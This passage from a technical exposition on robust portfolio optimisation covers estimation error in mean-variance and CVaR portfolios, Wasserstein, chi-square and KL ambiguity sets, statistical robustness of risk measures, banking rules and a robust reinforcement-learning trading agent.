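Richard Michaud argued in 1989 that such results are typical, because mean-variance optimisation in effect maximises estimation error. It gives large weights to assets whose returns are overestimated or whose variances are underestimated, and shorts assets with the opposite errors. Optimisers choose overrated robot actions for the same reason, but short positions can multiply an investor's exposure to an error.

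DeMiguel and colleagues tested 14 models on seven sets of monthly returns. Each month, they estimated μ and Σ from the previous 120 months, computed the weights and recorded the portfolio's return over the next month. The benchmark put 1/N of wealth in each asset and used no data. None of the models was consistently better than equal weights on Sharpe ratio (the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by its standard deviation), mean-variance utility or turnover. The table gives monthly Sharpe ratios for three of the data sets. The second column shows the ratios Markowitz weights would have achieved if the investor had known the whole record's means and covariances in advance.

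| Data | Markowitz, with hindsight | Markowitz, in the test | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| International stock indexes | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

Portfolios that ignored expected returns, minimised variance and excluded short positions did much better. They had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal weights in four of the six data sets with separate results, but most of these differences were not statistically significant.

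DeMiguel and colleagues also considered an early robust portfolio, which is optimized for the worst expected returns in a set. It is a weighted average of the Markowitz and minimum-variance portfolios, so they assumed its performance would fall between theirs and did not report it separately. That assumption is plausible but not guaranteed to hold, because a mixture of two portfolios can have a higher Sharpe ratio than either.

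### Centuries of data

A short calculation shows why 120 months are too few. Suppose the investor knows Σ, estimates μ from M months of normally distributed returns, and can also hold a risk-free asset. Measure all returns above the risk-free rate. The ideal holdings are Σ⁻¹μ/(2c), but the investor has to use the estimate μ̂ in place of μ. Let S be the Sharpe ratio of the ideal portfolio, so that S² = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Estimation error raises the average of μ̂ᵀΣ⁻¹μ̂ to S² + N/M, and the investor's expected utility is therefore

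(1/(4c)) · (S² − N/M).

Equal weights with Sharpe ratio Sₑ, combined with the risk-free asset in the best proportion, give Sₑ²/(4c). Optimising pays only if

M > N / (S² − Sₑ²).

With 25 assets and monthly Sharpe ratios of 0.15 for the ideal portfolio and 0.12 for equal weights, the investor needs 3,086 months of data. Estimating Σ as well raises this only to about 3,240, which fits DeMiguel and colleagues' finding that errors in expected returns cause most of the loss in performance. For parameters matched to the US stock market, they estimate that the investor needs more than 3,000 months for 25 assets and more than 6,000 for 50, or about 250 and 500 years. In their simulations, models designed to cope with estimation error needed only moderately less data. Optimisation is more promising with few assets, and it did relatively well in the one data set with only three.

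Markowitz portfolios also look safer than they are. Hu (2026), in *Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, simulated 50 assets for which the lowest variance that meets the return target is 0.0328. The estimated minimum was between 0.0105 and 0.0150 in five samples of 100 observations, and between 0.0323 and 0.0342 with 10,000 observations. Overfitting explains much of the underestimate in the small samples. When returns are normally distributed, fitting 50 weights to 100 observations gives an estimated minimum variance that is on average half the true minimum, even without a return target.

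Hu proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, and that its size depends on the fourth moments of the returns, which are large when extreme returns are common. In a simulation with tails so heavy that the fourth moment did not exist, the errors were still lopsided after 10,000 observations, so a confidence interval based on the normal distribution would be unreliable.

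### Moving the historical returns

A set based on the Wasserstein distance includes distributions with outcomes absent from the historical record, unlike the reweightings behind CVaR and entropic risk. The record can be treated as n points, one per month, each with probability 1/n and one coordinate per asset. An adversary may move these points in any direction, or split them and move the pieces. The version of the distance used here, called order two, is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that the points must move to turn the record into another distribution.

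The distance must be squared because variance is quadratic. If the cost were the distance alone, the adversary could move a probability of 0.0001 over a distance of 100 at a cost of 0.01, adding about 1 to the variance. Moving a probability of 0.000001 over a distance of 10,000 would have the same cost but add about 100. Smaller probabilities moved over longer distances at that cost would add still more, so the worst-case variance would be infinite.

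Blanchet, Chen and Zhou (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection with Wasserstein Distances*, minimise the worst variance over all distributions within a distance r of the record. They also require the worst mean over the same set to reach the target. Their main theorem turns this into an ordinary problem with a penalty on the weights:

min over w of √(wᵀΣ̂w) + r‖w‖, subject to wᵀμ̂ ≥ τ + r‖w‖.

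Here μ̂ and Σ̂ are the estimates from the record, and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, √(w₁² + … + w_N²).

The penalty comes from how far the adversary can move the portfolio's returns. Changing one month's asset returns by a vector d changes the portfolio's return by wᵀd, which is at most ‖w‖ times the length of d. The adversary can therefore shift the portfolio's monthly returns by at most r‖w‖ in root-mean-square terms. It lowers the mean most by subtracting r‖w‖ from the portfolio's return in every month. It raises the volatility most by pushing each month's return away from the average, in proportion to how far away it already is. This raises the volatility by r‖w‖, which is the largest possible increase because the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations.

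The published proof is longer because variance is not linear in the probabilities. Hu shortens it by writing the variance as the minimum over t of E((X − t)²) and moving this minimum outside the adversary's maximum. An exchange of this kind made the CVaR algorithm fail on the two-state problem, but it is valid here because the expression is convex in t and linear in the probabilities.

The worst mean and the worst variance occur under different distributions, so the method in effect guards against two adversaries, each with the full budget. Hu also studies a weighted sum of mean and variance, where a single adversary must divide its budget between lowering the mean and raising the variance. The penalty is then no longer a simple multiple of ‖w‖.

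Even at a small radius, the 635% portfolio has a lower worst-case mean than equal weights. Its weight vector has a length of 8.3, compared with 0.71 for equal weights. At r = 1%, its worst-case mean is therefore 6.1% (14.4 − 8.3), below the 7.8% (8.5 − 0.7) for equal weights.

### Two uncorrelated assets

Suppose two uncorrelated assets have estimated volatilities of 20% and 10%, and the return target is low enough not to matter. The minimum-variance portfolio puts 0.01/(0.04 + 0.01) = 20% in the first asset and 80% in the second. With x for the weight of the first asset, the robust investor minimises

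√(0.04x² + 0.01(1 − x)²) + r · √(x² + (1 − x)²).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

(0.05x − 0.01) / √(0.04x² + 0.01(1 − x)²) = r(1 − 2x) / √(x² + (1 − x)²).

At r = 10%, x = 0.298 makes both sides equal to about 0.053, so the investor holds roughly 30% of the first asset and 70% of the second.

| Radius r | Weights | Estimated volatility | Worst-case volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20/80 | 8.9% | 8.9% |
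| 10% | 30/70 | 9.2% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 42/58 | 10.2% | 46.0% |
| Approaching infinity | 50/50 | 11.2% | Infinite |

The weights move towards 50/50 because equal weights form the shortest vector of all weights that add up to 1. At r = 10%, the robust portfolio's worst-case volatility is only 0.4 percentage points lower than the 20/80 portfolio's 17.2%.

The penalty depends on how the adversary measures distance. If distance is the largest change in any single asset's return, the penalty is r times the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 for every portfolio without short positions, so the penalty discourages only short selling. Blanchet and colleagues tried this version and found its performance very volatile.

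### Choosing the radius

A radius close to zero has almost no effect, and a very large one produces equal weights whatever the data are. Errors in an estimated volatility shrink as 1/√n, and Blanchet and colleagues argue that the radius should shrink at the same rate. They look for the smallest radius at which, with 95% confidence, the truly optimal portfolio is optimal for at least one distribution in the set. This is a weaker requirement than including the true distribution itself, which would take a much larger radius when there are many assets. Their formula, which is slightly conservative, is

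r² = q/n, where q is the 95th percentile of ‖Z‖² / (4(1 − μᵀA⁻¹μ)).

Z is a normally distributed vector of estimation errors, with one entry per asset, and A is the matrix of expected products of returns, E(RRᵀ).

They then lower the return target just enough to keep the truly optimal portfolio eligible with a chosen confidence. Without this step, the penalty in the constraint could exclude every portfolio. At r = 10%, the 30/70 portfolio would need an estimated return of 12.6% to meet a target of 5%. The two choices have separate confidence levels, and the joint level is unknown.

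### Seventeen years of the S&P 500

Blanchet and colleagues tested their portfolios on S&P 500 stocks between 2000 and 2016. They ran the test on 100 random draws of 100 stocks, recomputing the weights every month from the previous ten years of data. The robust portfolios ended with some of the highest wealth, as did equal weights and a Markowitz portfolio that used the Fama–French factor model to estimate means and covariances. Ordinary Markowitz portfolios ended with much less. The robust portfolios also had slightly higher returns and Sharpe ratios than equal weights, and their monthly turnover was mostly below 10%.

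The advantage over Markowitz is convincing, but much of it may come from the robust portfolios being close to equally weighted. Raising the target return from 5% to 20% barely changed their average wealth, which suggests that the estimated returns had little influence on them. All 100 draws also cover the same 17 years, so they are far from independent. Blanchet and colleagues acknowledge that their theory for choosing the radius needs many more observations than assets, but the test had 100 stocks and only 108 observations.

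Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Learning for High-dimensional Mean-variance Portfolio*, also found that the method performed much like equal weighting. They attribute this to a radius that is often too large when there are many assets. In the formula above, ‖Z‖² adds up one squared error per asset, so r grows with the number of assets. They instead apply the Wasserstein set only to a few common factors that drive most stocks. As the radius grows, their weights approach those of a minimum-variance portfolio instead of equal weights. In their test on S&P 500 stocks from 2000 to 2019, this version had the lowest risk and the highest Sharpe ratio of the strategies compared, including that of Blanchet and colleagues.

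### Variance as protection for the mean

So far the variance has been something to protect, but subtracting a variance already protects the mean. The chi-square divergence χ²(Q, P) is the average under P of (q/p − 1)², where q/p is the factor by which an adversary changes an outcome's probability. Suppose the adversary pays 1/(4c) per unit of this divergence. Then

min over Q of { E_Q(X) + (1/(4c)) · χ²(Q, P) } = E(X) − c · Var(X),

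provided that the adversary's best factors are not negative. With m for the mean, they are 1 − 2c(x − m) for an outcome x. In the bet from the first section, which pays 10 or loses 20, c = 0.05 raises the probability of the loss from 5% to 19.25%. The mean falls from 8.5 to 4.23, and adding the adversary's payment of 2.14 gives the familiar utility of 6.36.

If the adversary instead faces a hard limit η on the divergence, and its factors again stay non-negative, the worst mean is

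E(X) − √(η · Var(X)).

This version links the penalty to the amount of data. With n independent observations and η = 2.7/n, the worst mean is the estimated mean minus 1.64 standard errors, the usual one-sided 95% confidence limit.

The worst-case variance, found in the same way, depends on the fourth moment. For a normal distribution, the worst variance within a chi-square limit η of at most 2 is σ²(1 + √(2η)), so η = 0.02 raises the variance by 20%. Hu derives a general formula for portfolios, which requires a finite fourth moment. The corresponding formula for a KL set requires an exponential of the squared return to have a finite mean. A nominal distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, fails this condition, and the worst-case variance over any KL set around it is infinite.

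### A free lottery ticket that lowers the score

The chi-square formula also explains why mean-variance utility can violate monotonicity. The adversary's factor is negative for any outcome more than 1/(2c) above the mean, so raising such an outcome further lowers the utility.

Suppose an investor with c = 0.05 is sure to receive 5 and is offered a free ticket that turns the 5 into 100 with probability 0.05. The mean rises to 9.75, but the variance rises from 0 to 429, and the utility falls from 5 to −11.7. The investor would refuse the ticket, although it cannot reduce the payoff.

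Monotone mean-variance utility is the corrected rule from the section on the linear controller. It keeps the adversary's factors at zero or above. Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and colleagues proposed it for portfolios in 2009. In the example, the worst valid distribution gives the 100 a probability of zero. The penalty for this change is 0.26, so the ticket raises the utility to 5.26. Equivalently, monotone mean-variance utility is the highest ordinary mean-variance utility the investor can reach if allowed to throw money away. Here the investor would keep only 15.5 of the 100, which also gives 5.26.

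### Plans that the investor will not follow

Over several periods, mean-variance plans have a problem that more data cannot cure. Let R be the final result and s the state halfway through. The variance splits into two parts:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | s)] + Var(E[R | s]).

The second part is how much the average result varies from state to state. It matters to an investor at the start, but not to one who has already reached a particular state.

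Suppose an investor with c = 0.05 will have either 20 or 0 after the first period, with equal probability. If the result is 0, the investor can then take a gamble that wins 6 or loses 4 with equal probability. Before the first period, the investor plans to take the gamble, because it raises the utility of the whole plan from 5 to 5.36. The gamble adds 12.5 to the first part of the variance but removes 9.75 from the second, since it brings the average result after a bad start closer to 20. Once the investor has 0, the second part is zero. The gamble then has a mean of 1 and a variance of 25, so its utility is −0.25, and the investor refuses it.

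One response is to commit to the original plan. Another is to treat the investor at each date as a separate player and look for a plan that no player wants to change, as Suleyman Basak and Georgy Chabakauri did in 2010.

Commitment can be dangerous if the model is wrong. Because the variance is the minimum of E((R − t)²) over t, a committed investor in effect minimises the average squared distance from a target wealth of t + 1/(2c), where t is the plan's expected result. The further wealth falls below the target, the more the investor bets. If the investor can make repeated even-money bets and believes that each wins with probability 0.6, the best stake is always 20% of the shortfall. With a wealth of 100 and a target of 150, six losses in a row leave only 0.7. Under the nominal model, the probability of this is 0.4%. If the true chance of winning is 0.4, the probability is 4.7%, and ruin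 is certain if the betting continues long enough.

Blanchet and colleagues included a committed continuous-time mean-variance plan, rebalanced monthly, in their S&P 500 test. The plan's average wealth rose sharply and then collapsed, and the plan went bankrupt in all 100 draws. They explain that such plans respond to past results as if the model were correct, so errors in the model compound.

### Why exact planning is hard

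Finding the best committed plan in an MDP is also computationally hard. In 2011, Shie Mannor and John Tsitsiklis proved that maximising the expected total reward of a finite run, under a limit on the variance of that reward, is NP-hard for some classes of policies. For others it is strongly NP-hard, meaning hard even when all the numbers involved are small. They also showed that using the history or choosing actions at random can improve the result.

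In a simple example of the difficulty, a coin toss decides between a fixed reward of 11 and a series of choices in which the decision-maker can accept or decline rewards of 3, 5 and 8. The variance can be zero only if some of these rewards add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. For long lists of large numbers, deciding whether such a selection exists is NP-hard.

The difficulty is milder when the rewards are small whole numbers and the policy may depend on the total reward so far. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give exact and approximate algorithms whose running time depends on the size of the rewards. The reward tracking described for optimized certainty equivalents also works for mean-variance utility itself.

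### Robust plans over several periods

Applying monotone mean-variance utility afresh at every step avoids both the inconsistency and the hardness. This utility is a convex risk measure, so by the result of Zhang and colleagues the nested problem is equivalent to a soft-robust MDP with a chi-square penalty, and dynamic programming can solve it. However, the planner then penalises the variance of each next state's value instead of the variance of the total. In the example above, it would refuse the gamble from the start, although accepting the gamble gives better overall mean-variance utility.

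An adversary with a new budget at every step can also be too pessimistic for portfolio choice. *Bayesian Distributionally Robust Merton Problem with Nonlinear Wasserstein Projections* (Blanchet, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the adversary act only once, before trading begins. The investor treats the assets' average growth rates as unknown but fixed over a short horizon, starts with a probability distribution over them, and learns from prices while trading. The adversary may change that initial distribution within a Wasserstein ball. The investor must commit to the resulting plan, because the robust problem is not consistent over time.

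In tests on simulated and real data, this plan was less pessimistic than one that guards against a new adversary at every moment. It also did better than the one-period robust Markowitz portfolio when the investor could trade often. Its objective is the expected utility of final wealth, not the mean and variance, and the method assumes volatilities are known.

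## A CVaR portfolio under the worst plausible distribution

Every month of the record helps to estimate variance, but CVaR depends only on the worst months, and a short record contains very few of them. Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn measured how much this harms portfolios that minimise CVaR in *Fragility of CVaR in portfolio optimization* (2009), later published as *Conditional value-at-risk in portfolio optimization: Coherent but fragile* (2011). Losses are positive in their work and in the formulas below, so a lower CVaR is better.

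### Half an observation in the tail

Lim and colleagues simulated five stock indexes, using means and covariances from 299 months of data up to 2009. They drew artificial histories of 50, 200 and 400 months, with 50 histories of each length. For every history, they computed the portfolio with the lowest estimated CVaR at α = 0.01 and the one with the lowest estimated variance, then worked out how both would perform under the true distribution.

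At α = 0.01, the tail of a 50-month record holds half an observation, so the estimated CVaR is the loss in the worst month. For normal returns, the worst of 50 months is on average 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, while the true CVaR is 2.67 below. The estimate is therefore about 16% too low even before optimisation. Optimisation makes the underestimate worse because it favours weights that happened to avoid the bad months. With five assets, short selling and no return target, the chosen portfolio has five months tied for the worst, and the other 45 months don't affect its weights.

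The table shows the range of monthly CVaRs across the 50 histories, each 50 months long. The investor knows the true expected returns and aims for 0.4% a month above the risk-free rate.

| Returns | Minimum variance, true CVaR | Minimum CVaR, true CVaR | Minimum CVaR, as estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6.1–6.9% | 6.2–9.4% | 1.7–5.9% |
| Normal, with rare shared crashes | 27–30% | 27–106% | 11–50% |

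In the second row, all five indexes crash together with a probability of 5% a month, and the size of the crash is exponentially distributed. Investors use CVaR because of markets like this one, but minimising variance gave a lower and much steadier CVaR. The possible gain from minimising CVaR was also small. Without a return target, the CVaR portfolios built from 50-month histories had true CVaRs ranging from 22% to 111%, compared with 23% to 24% for the minimum-variance portfolios.

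More data helps and can reverse the ranking. In a third market, where crashes have a power-law tail, the true CVaRs with 400 months of data and no return target were 9.9% to 11.8% for the CVaR portfolios and 9.8% to 15.8% for the minimum-variance ones. But 400 months is 33 years, and Lim and colleagues note that risk managers rarely use data more than five years old. Both methods do badly if the investor also has to estimate the expected returns. In the normal market with 50 months of data, the true CVaR then ranges from about 5% to 22% for either portfolio.

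Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, describe a more drastic failure. If one asset did better than another in every month of the record, buying the first and shorting the second would never have lost money. Doubling that position lowers the estimated CVaR further, so without a limit on short selling there is no best portfolio. The same happens under every coherent risk measure. A long-short mix of many assets can cause the same problem. If returns are normal with equal means and the investor minimises the loss in the worst of 50 months, the chance that such a mix exists is about 39% with 25 assets and negligible with five.

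### A known mean and standard deviation

One response is to stop reading the tail from the data. Suppose the investor trusts only the mean m and the standard deviation s of the portfolio's loss, and wants the highest CVaR that any distribution with those two values can have. Let T be the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes, which is the CVaR, and U the average in the rest. Since αT + (1 − α)U = m, U lies below m by α/(1 − α) times as much as T lies above it. The total variance is at least the variance between the two groups:

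s² ≥ α(T − m)² + (1 − α)(U − m)² = (α/(1 − α)) · (T − m)².

Rearranging gives

CVaR ≤ m + √((1 − α)/α) · s.

A loss that takes only the values T and U, with probabilities α and 1 − α, reaches this bound. The multiplier on s is 4.36 at α = 0.05 and 9.95 at α = 0.01, compared with 2.06 and 2.67 for a normal distribution. The bet from the first section, which loses 20 with probability 5% and otherwise pays 10, is the worst case at α = 0.05. Its mean loss is −8.5 and its standard deviation is 6.54, so the bound is −8.5 + 4.36 × 6.54 = 20, which equals the bet's CVaR.

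Laurent El Ghaoui, Maksim Oks and François Oustry found the same multiplier for worst-case VaR in 2003, and extended the method to means and covariances known only within bounds. VaR and CVaR share a multiplier because the worst distribution has a single bad value, and VaR also equals that value if the value's probability is even slightly above α. Li (2016), in *Closed-form solutions for worst-case law invariant risk measures*, points out that such formulas make worst-case measures easier to use and understand.

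For a portfolio with known means and a binding return target, only s depends on the weights, so minimising worst-case CVaR is the same as minimising variance. The minimum-variance column in the table therefore also tests this robust method, with covariances estimated from 50 months. The method did well, even though the returns in the second row were far from normal.

### Probabilities that are wrong by a factor of K

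Suppose instead that the investor has a complete nominal distribution P but fears that any outcome may be up to K times as likely as P implies. The worst-case CVaR at level α is then the ordinary CVaR under P at the stricter level α/K.

The proof uses the dual form of CVaR from the first section. The CVaR under Q is the highest expected loss under any distribution R that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as Q does. *Robustness in the Optimization of Risk Measures* (Embrechts, Schied and Wang, 2018) states this result for every loss with a finite mean.

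For the upper bound, let Q be any distribution allowed by the factor K relative to P, and let R be any distribution allowed by the factor 1/α relative to Q. Then R makes no outcome more than K/α times as likely as P does, so the expected loss under R is at most the CVaR under P at level α/K.

For the other direction, let R be the distribution that attains the CVaR under P at level α/K, and write r for its density relative to P, so r ≤ K/α. We need a Q between them, with a density q that satisfies

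αr ≤ q ≤ K and an average of 1 under P.

The left inequality ensures that R is at most 1/α times Q. The lower limit αr averages α, which is below 1, and the upper limit K is at least 1, so a suitable mixture of the two limits works:

q = αr + t · (K − αr), with t = (1 − α)/(K − α).

Its average is α + t(K − α) = 1. Under this Q, the CVaR at level α is at least the expected loss under R, which completes the proof.

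For a normal distribution, K = 2 changes α from 0.05 to 0.025 and raises the multiplier only from 2.06 to 2.34. The same K raises CVaR more when the tail is heavier. If the probability of a loss above x falls as 1/x³, K = 2 raises CVaR by 26%. The result covers only a single period, because a limit of K at every step would compound, as it does in nested CVaR.

### Returns that the record does not contain

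A Wasserstein ball also allows new outcomes. Take the order-one distance, which limits the average movement, and measure the distance between two vectors of asset returns by ordinary length. The worst-case CVaR within radius r of the record is

CVaR + (r/α) · ‖w‖.

The worst-case CVaR can exceed the original CVaR by at most r‖w‖/α, because the portfolio's loss moves by at most r‖w‖ on average and CVaR can magnify that change by at most 1/α, as derived for the robots. An adversary can reach this bound by moving only the worst share α of the distribution, by a distance r/α, which makes the average movement α · r/α = r.

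This requires a loss that is linear in the returns, and returns that can take any value. A share cannot lose more than its price, so the formula may overstate the worst case when the portfolio has no short positions and the radius is large.

The extra term depends heavily on the order of the distance. The order-two distance of the previous section limits the root-mean-square movement, so the adversary can move the worst share by at most r/√α, and the extra term is r‖w‖/√α. At α = 0.05, the extra term is 20r‖w‖ with order one and about 4.5r‖w‖ with order two.

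### Choosing the threshold before the distribution

By the threshold formula, CVaR for losses is the minimum over z of z + (1/α) · E(max(L − z, 0)). Worst-case CVaR is therefore a maximum over distributions of a minimum over thresholds. Computation is much easier with the minimum on the outside, because a solver can then choose the weights and the threshold together:

min over w and z of max over Q in 𝒬 of { z + (1/α) · E_Q(max(−wᵀR − z, 0)) }.

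The swap is valid for the same reason as in the variance problem of the previous section, provided that 𝒬 is convex and the VaRs of all its distributions lie in one bounded interval. For each Q, the expression in braces is jointly convex in w and z. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so the robust problem is still convex and any local optimum is global.

If 𝒬 is not convex, the swapped problem can overstate the worst-case CVaR. Suppose there are two candidate models at α = 0.1. In the first, the loss is 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, so CVaR is 5. In the second, the loss is always 6, so CVaR is 6. The worst case is 6, but the swapped problem gives 7.9, which is the CVaR of a mixture in which the first model applies about 95% of the time. An investor who believes that one of the two models is permanently right would therefore overstate the risk by using the swap.

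Zhu and Fukushima (2009), in *Worst-Case Conditional Value-at-Risk with Application to Robust Portfolio Management*, avoid this problem by including the mixtures. They also consider sets in which each scenario's probability lies in an interval (a box) or all the probabilities together lie in an ellipsoid. For a record of n months, the factor-of-K set is a box in which every probability lies between 0 and K/n. Their 2005 technical report turns the resulting optimisation problems into linear and second-order cone programmes, which standard solvers handle efficiently, and illustrates them with market data and Monte Carlo simulations. In the software guide *Conditional Value-at-Risk in Robust Portfolio*, the portfolio must also reach its return target under every distribution in the set.

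### A limit on KL divergence

The swap also solves the problem for a KL ball, which contains every Q with KL(Q, P) ≤ η. Once z is fixed, the adversary simply maximises an expected value. As in the section on the linear controller, the worst expected value under a KL limit is the lowest penalised value over all penalty rates t, plus t times the limit. The worst-case CVaR is therefore

min over z and t > 0 of { z + tη + t · log E_P( exp( max(L − z, 0)/(αt) ) ) }.

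The expectation must be finite for some t, so the probability of large losses has to fall at least exponentially. Under a power-law tail, the worst-case CVaR is infinite for every η above zero, because an adversary can make extremely large losses slightly more likely, which adds little to the divergence but can raise the expected loss without limit.

The table applies all four sets to the bet at α = 0.1, where the nominal CVaR is a loss of 5. The set sizes are only illustrative, although about 190 observations would justify the KL limit of 0.01.

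| Ambiguity set | Worst-case CVaR |
|---|---|
| Wasserstein, order one, r = 0.5 | 10 |
| Same mean and standard deviation | 11.1 |
| Any outcome up to 1.5 times as likely | 12.5 |
| KL divergence up to 0.01 | 15.1 |

In the last row, the adversary raises the probability of the loss from 5% to 8.4%, and the best t is about 545. Those two sets never give more than 20, the biggest loss in the model, however large K or η becomes. The Wasserstein set reaches 25 at r = 2.

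This limit matters for the investor with 50 months of data. At α = 0.01, the estimated CVaR already equals the worst loss on record. Reweighting the record cannot raise it, so a factor of K or a KL ball around the record would leave the fragile portfolio unchanged. Reweighting does not solve the long-short problem either, because a position that gained in every month still gains under any weights. A large enough Wasserstein radius does solve it, because each doubling of the position then adds more to the penalty than it takes off the estimated CVaR.

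The Wasserstein term is also a familiar penalty on the size of the weight vector. *Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) describes limiting that size as the standard remedy for estimation error in mean-variance problems. For mean-CVaR problems, the paper proposes penalising portfolios whose estimated mean and CVaR are unreliable.

### Four meanings of "robust"

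Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010) argued in *Robustness and sensitivity analysis of risk measurement procedures* that the usual estimators of CVaR fail a robustness test from the statistician Frank Hampel. Researchers have disputed since then whether CVaR can be estimated robustly. An estimator passes the test if, for all large samples, a small change in the distribution behind the data causes only a small change in the distribution of the estimates. The paper measures change by the Lévy distance, under which moving a probability of 0.001 any distance counts as a change of at most 0.001.

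VaR estimated from historical data passes this test wherever the quantile is unique, but CVaR estimated the same way fails it for every distribution. Cont and colleagues illustrate the difference with 1,000 loss scenarios for a bank's derivatives portfolio, where the worst 1% of losses start at $8.9 million (VaR) and average $9.3 million (CVaR). Their sensitivity formula implies that adding a single $20 million loss raises CVaR by about $1.1 million, or 12%. VaR changes by the same amount for any added loss above it, whether $10 million or $10 billion.

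They also show that the estimation method matters as much as the risk measure. If the analyst fits a normal distribution first, the effect of one extra observation grows with the square of its size for both VaR and CVaR, so VaR fails the test too.

Their suggested replacement averages VaR over a range of levels that stops just short of the most extreme losses. It passes the test but isn't coherent. They note that when the omitted share is smaller than one observation, the result is indistinguishable from historical CVaR. The test therefore separates two estimators that give practically the same output on the data at hand, which makes it a weak guide to choosing between them.

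Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle (2012), in *Comparative and qualitative robustness for law-invariant risk measures*, object to the test. Two distributions can be very close in Lévy distance and have completely different tails, so a measure can pass only by ignoring the tail. Even the ordinary average fails, as Cont and colleagues also acknowledge. Krätschmer and colleagues therefore replace pass or fail with an index, 1/p, where p is the lowest power such that estimates are stable whenever the distributions are close and their average p-th powers of the loss are also close. CVaR and the average both score 1, the highest possible score for a convex risk measure. A measure that adds a multiple of the downside standard deviation to the mean loss scores 1/2. By the same formula, entropic risk scores 0, because no finite power is enough to control an exponential.

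Much of this disagreement is about whether an extreme observation is an error or real information. Hampel's approach suits data with typing errors, where one absurd entry should not decide the result. In a record of market losses, an extreme entry may be the investor's only information about crashes.

Embrechts, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Aggregation-Robustness and Model Uncertainty of Regulatory Risk Measures*, consider a different error, in which a bank may know the distribution of each loss fairly well but not how the losses depend on each other. The paper defines a measure as aggregation-robust if, with the individual distributions fixed, a small change in the distribution of the total loss changes the measure only slightly. VaR does not have this property, but CVaR does, because fixing the individual distributions prevents probability from moving to arbitrarily large losses.

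In their example, two losses are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 and linked so that their sum is either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability. VaR at the 50% level is 0.5 by their definition. If the link fails 1% of the time and the losses are then independent, VaR rises to 1, while CVaR at the same level falls only from 1.5 to 1.498.

Larger errors about dependence are a problem for both measures. Embrechts, Wang and Wang computed the lowest and highest values for a mixed portfolio when nothing is known about dependence:

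| Number of risks | CVaR, worst 2.5% | VaR, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22–45 | 13–62 |
| 10 | 23–56 | 13–75 |
| 20 | 29–102 | 22–136 |

The range for CVaR is narrower, but its upper end is still 2 to 3.5 times its lower end. The highest CVaR is easy to calculate because it is the sum of the separate CVaRs. It occurs when all the risks produce their worst losses together.

### Banking rules and optimised positions

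The two levels in the table come from banking regulation. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, proposed replacing VaR for the worst 1% with expected shortfall (CVaR) for the worst 2.5%, according to *model risk of risk models*. For a normal distribution the two are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations, so the change matters mainly when tails are heavy. In 2018 Ruodu Wang's *Robustness issues on risk measures* listed the Basel rules as still using both measures, European insurance rules as using VaR and the Swiss ones as using expected shortfall. VaR is easier to check against results because a supervisor can count how often losses exceed it.

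Once a regulator picks a measure, banks choose positions that look good under it. Embrechts, Schied and Wang therefore call a measure robust if the risk of an optimised position changes only slightly when the model is slightly wrong. Under mild conditions, CVaR is robust in this sense but VaR is not.

In the example, an investor faces an exponentially distributed loss and has a limited budget for passing parts of it on to others. Cover for large losses costs more, so the cheapest way to lower VaR for the worst 1% is to keep the whole loss in that 1% of cases and limit it everywhere else. VaR under the model is then 0.77. If the rate of the exponential distribution is 0.999 instead of 1, the uncovered cases have a probability slightly above 1% and VaR is 4.61, the same as with no cover. Minimising CVaR for the worst 2.5% instead gives a CVaR of about 1.15 under the model, against 4.69 without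 cover. That figure changes by only about 0.5% even if the rate is wrong by half.

This is consistent with the fragile portfolios of Lim and colleagues because the two results concern different tasks. Embrechts, Schied and Wang prove that the error in CVaR vanishes as the model approaches the truth, and in their example the investor knows the shape of the distribution and estimates one number. The investor with 50 months of data knows neither the shape nor the dependence between assets, and has to infer the size of a loss that occurs on average once every 100 months.

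## A trading agent trained for both caution and a wrong market model

Unlike the investor in the previous section, who chooses a portfolio once, a trading agent chooses again every period, and bad luck or a wrong model can cause losses each time. Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, train neural networks to guard against both. Their agent applies a nested risk measure to its trading costs, counting profits as negative costs, and evaluates every step under the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball.

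### The worst quantile function

At each step the agent considers the cost-to-go Z, which is the cost of the next period plus the value of everything after it. Write q(u) for the quantile function of Z, the level that Z stays at or below with probability u. A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of these quantiles:

ρ(Z) = ∫ g(u) · q(u) du, for u from 0 to 1.

The weights g(u) average 1, and a cautious agent gives larger weights to worse quantiles. For CVaR, g is 1/α on the worst fraction α of outcomes and zero elsewhere.

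In most robust MDPs the adversary changes transition probabilities. Here it changes the distribution of Z directly, replacing q with another quantile function q̃ at a root-mean-square distance of at most ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the risk then rises by at most ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖² is the average of g². The adversary reaches this limit by adding a multiple of the weights themselves:

q̃(u) = q(u) + ε · g(u)/‖g‖.

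For CVaR, ‖g‖ is 1/√α, the factor already found for portfolios, so the rise is ε/√α.

An agent trained this way trades just like one trained without the ball, because the extra term, ε/√α, is the same for every policy. In the previous section, the ball surrounded the assets' returns, so the extra term contained the length of the weight vector and favoured diversified portfolios. Here the ball surrounds the agent's own costs, and the extra term doesn't contain that length. Coache and Jaimungal prove that the two policies are the same whenever ε and g are the same in every state and g never decreases.

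They therefore also require the worst distribution to keep the mean m and the standard deviation s of Z. Its quantile function is then

q̃(u) = m + { t · (q(u) − m) + g(u) − 1 } / b.

The number t is large when ε is small, which keeps q̃ close to q, and b restores the standard deviation to s.

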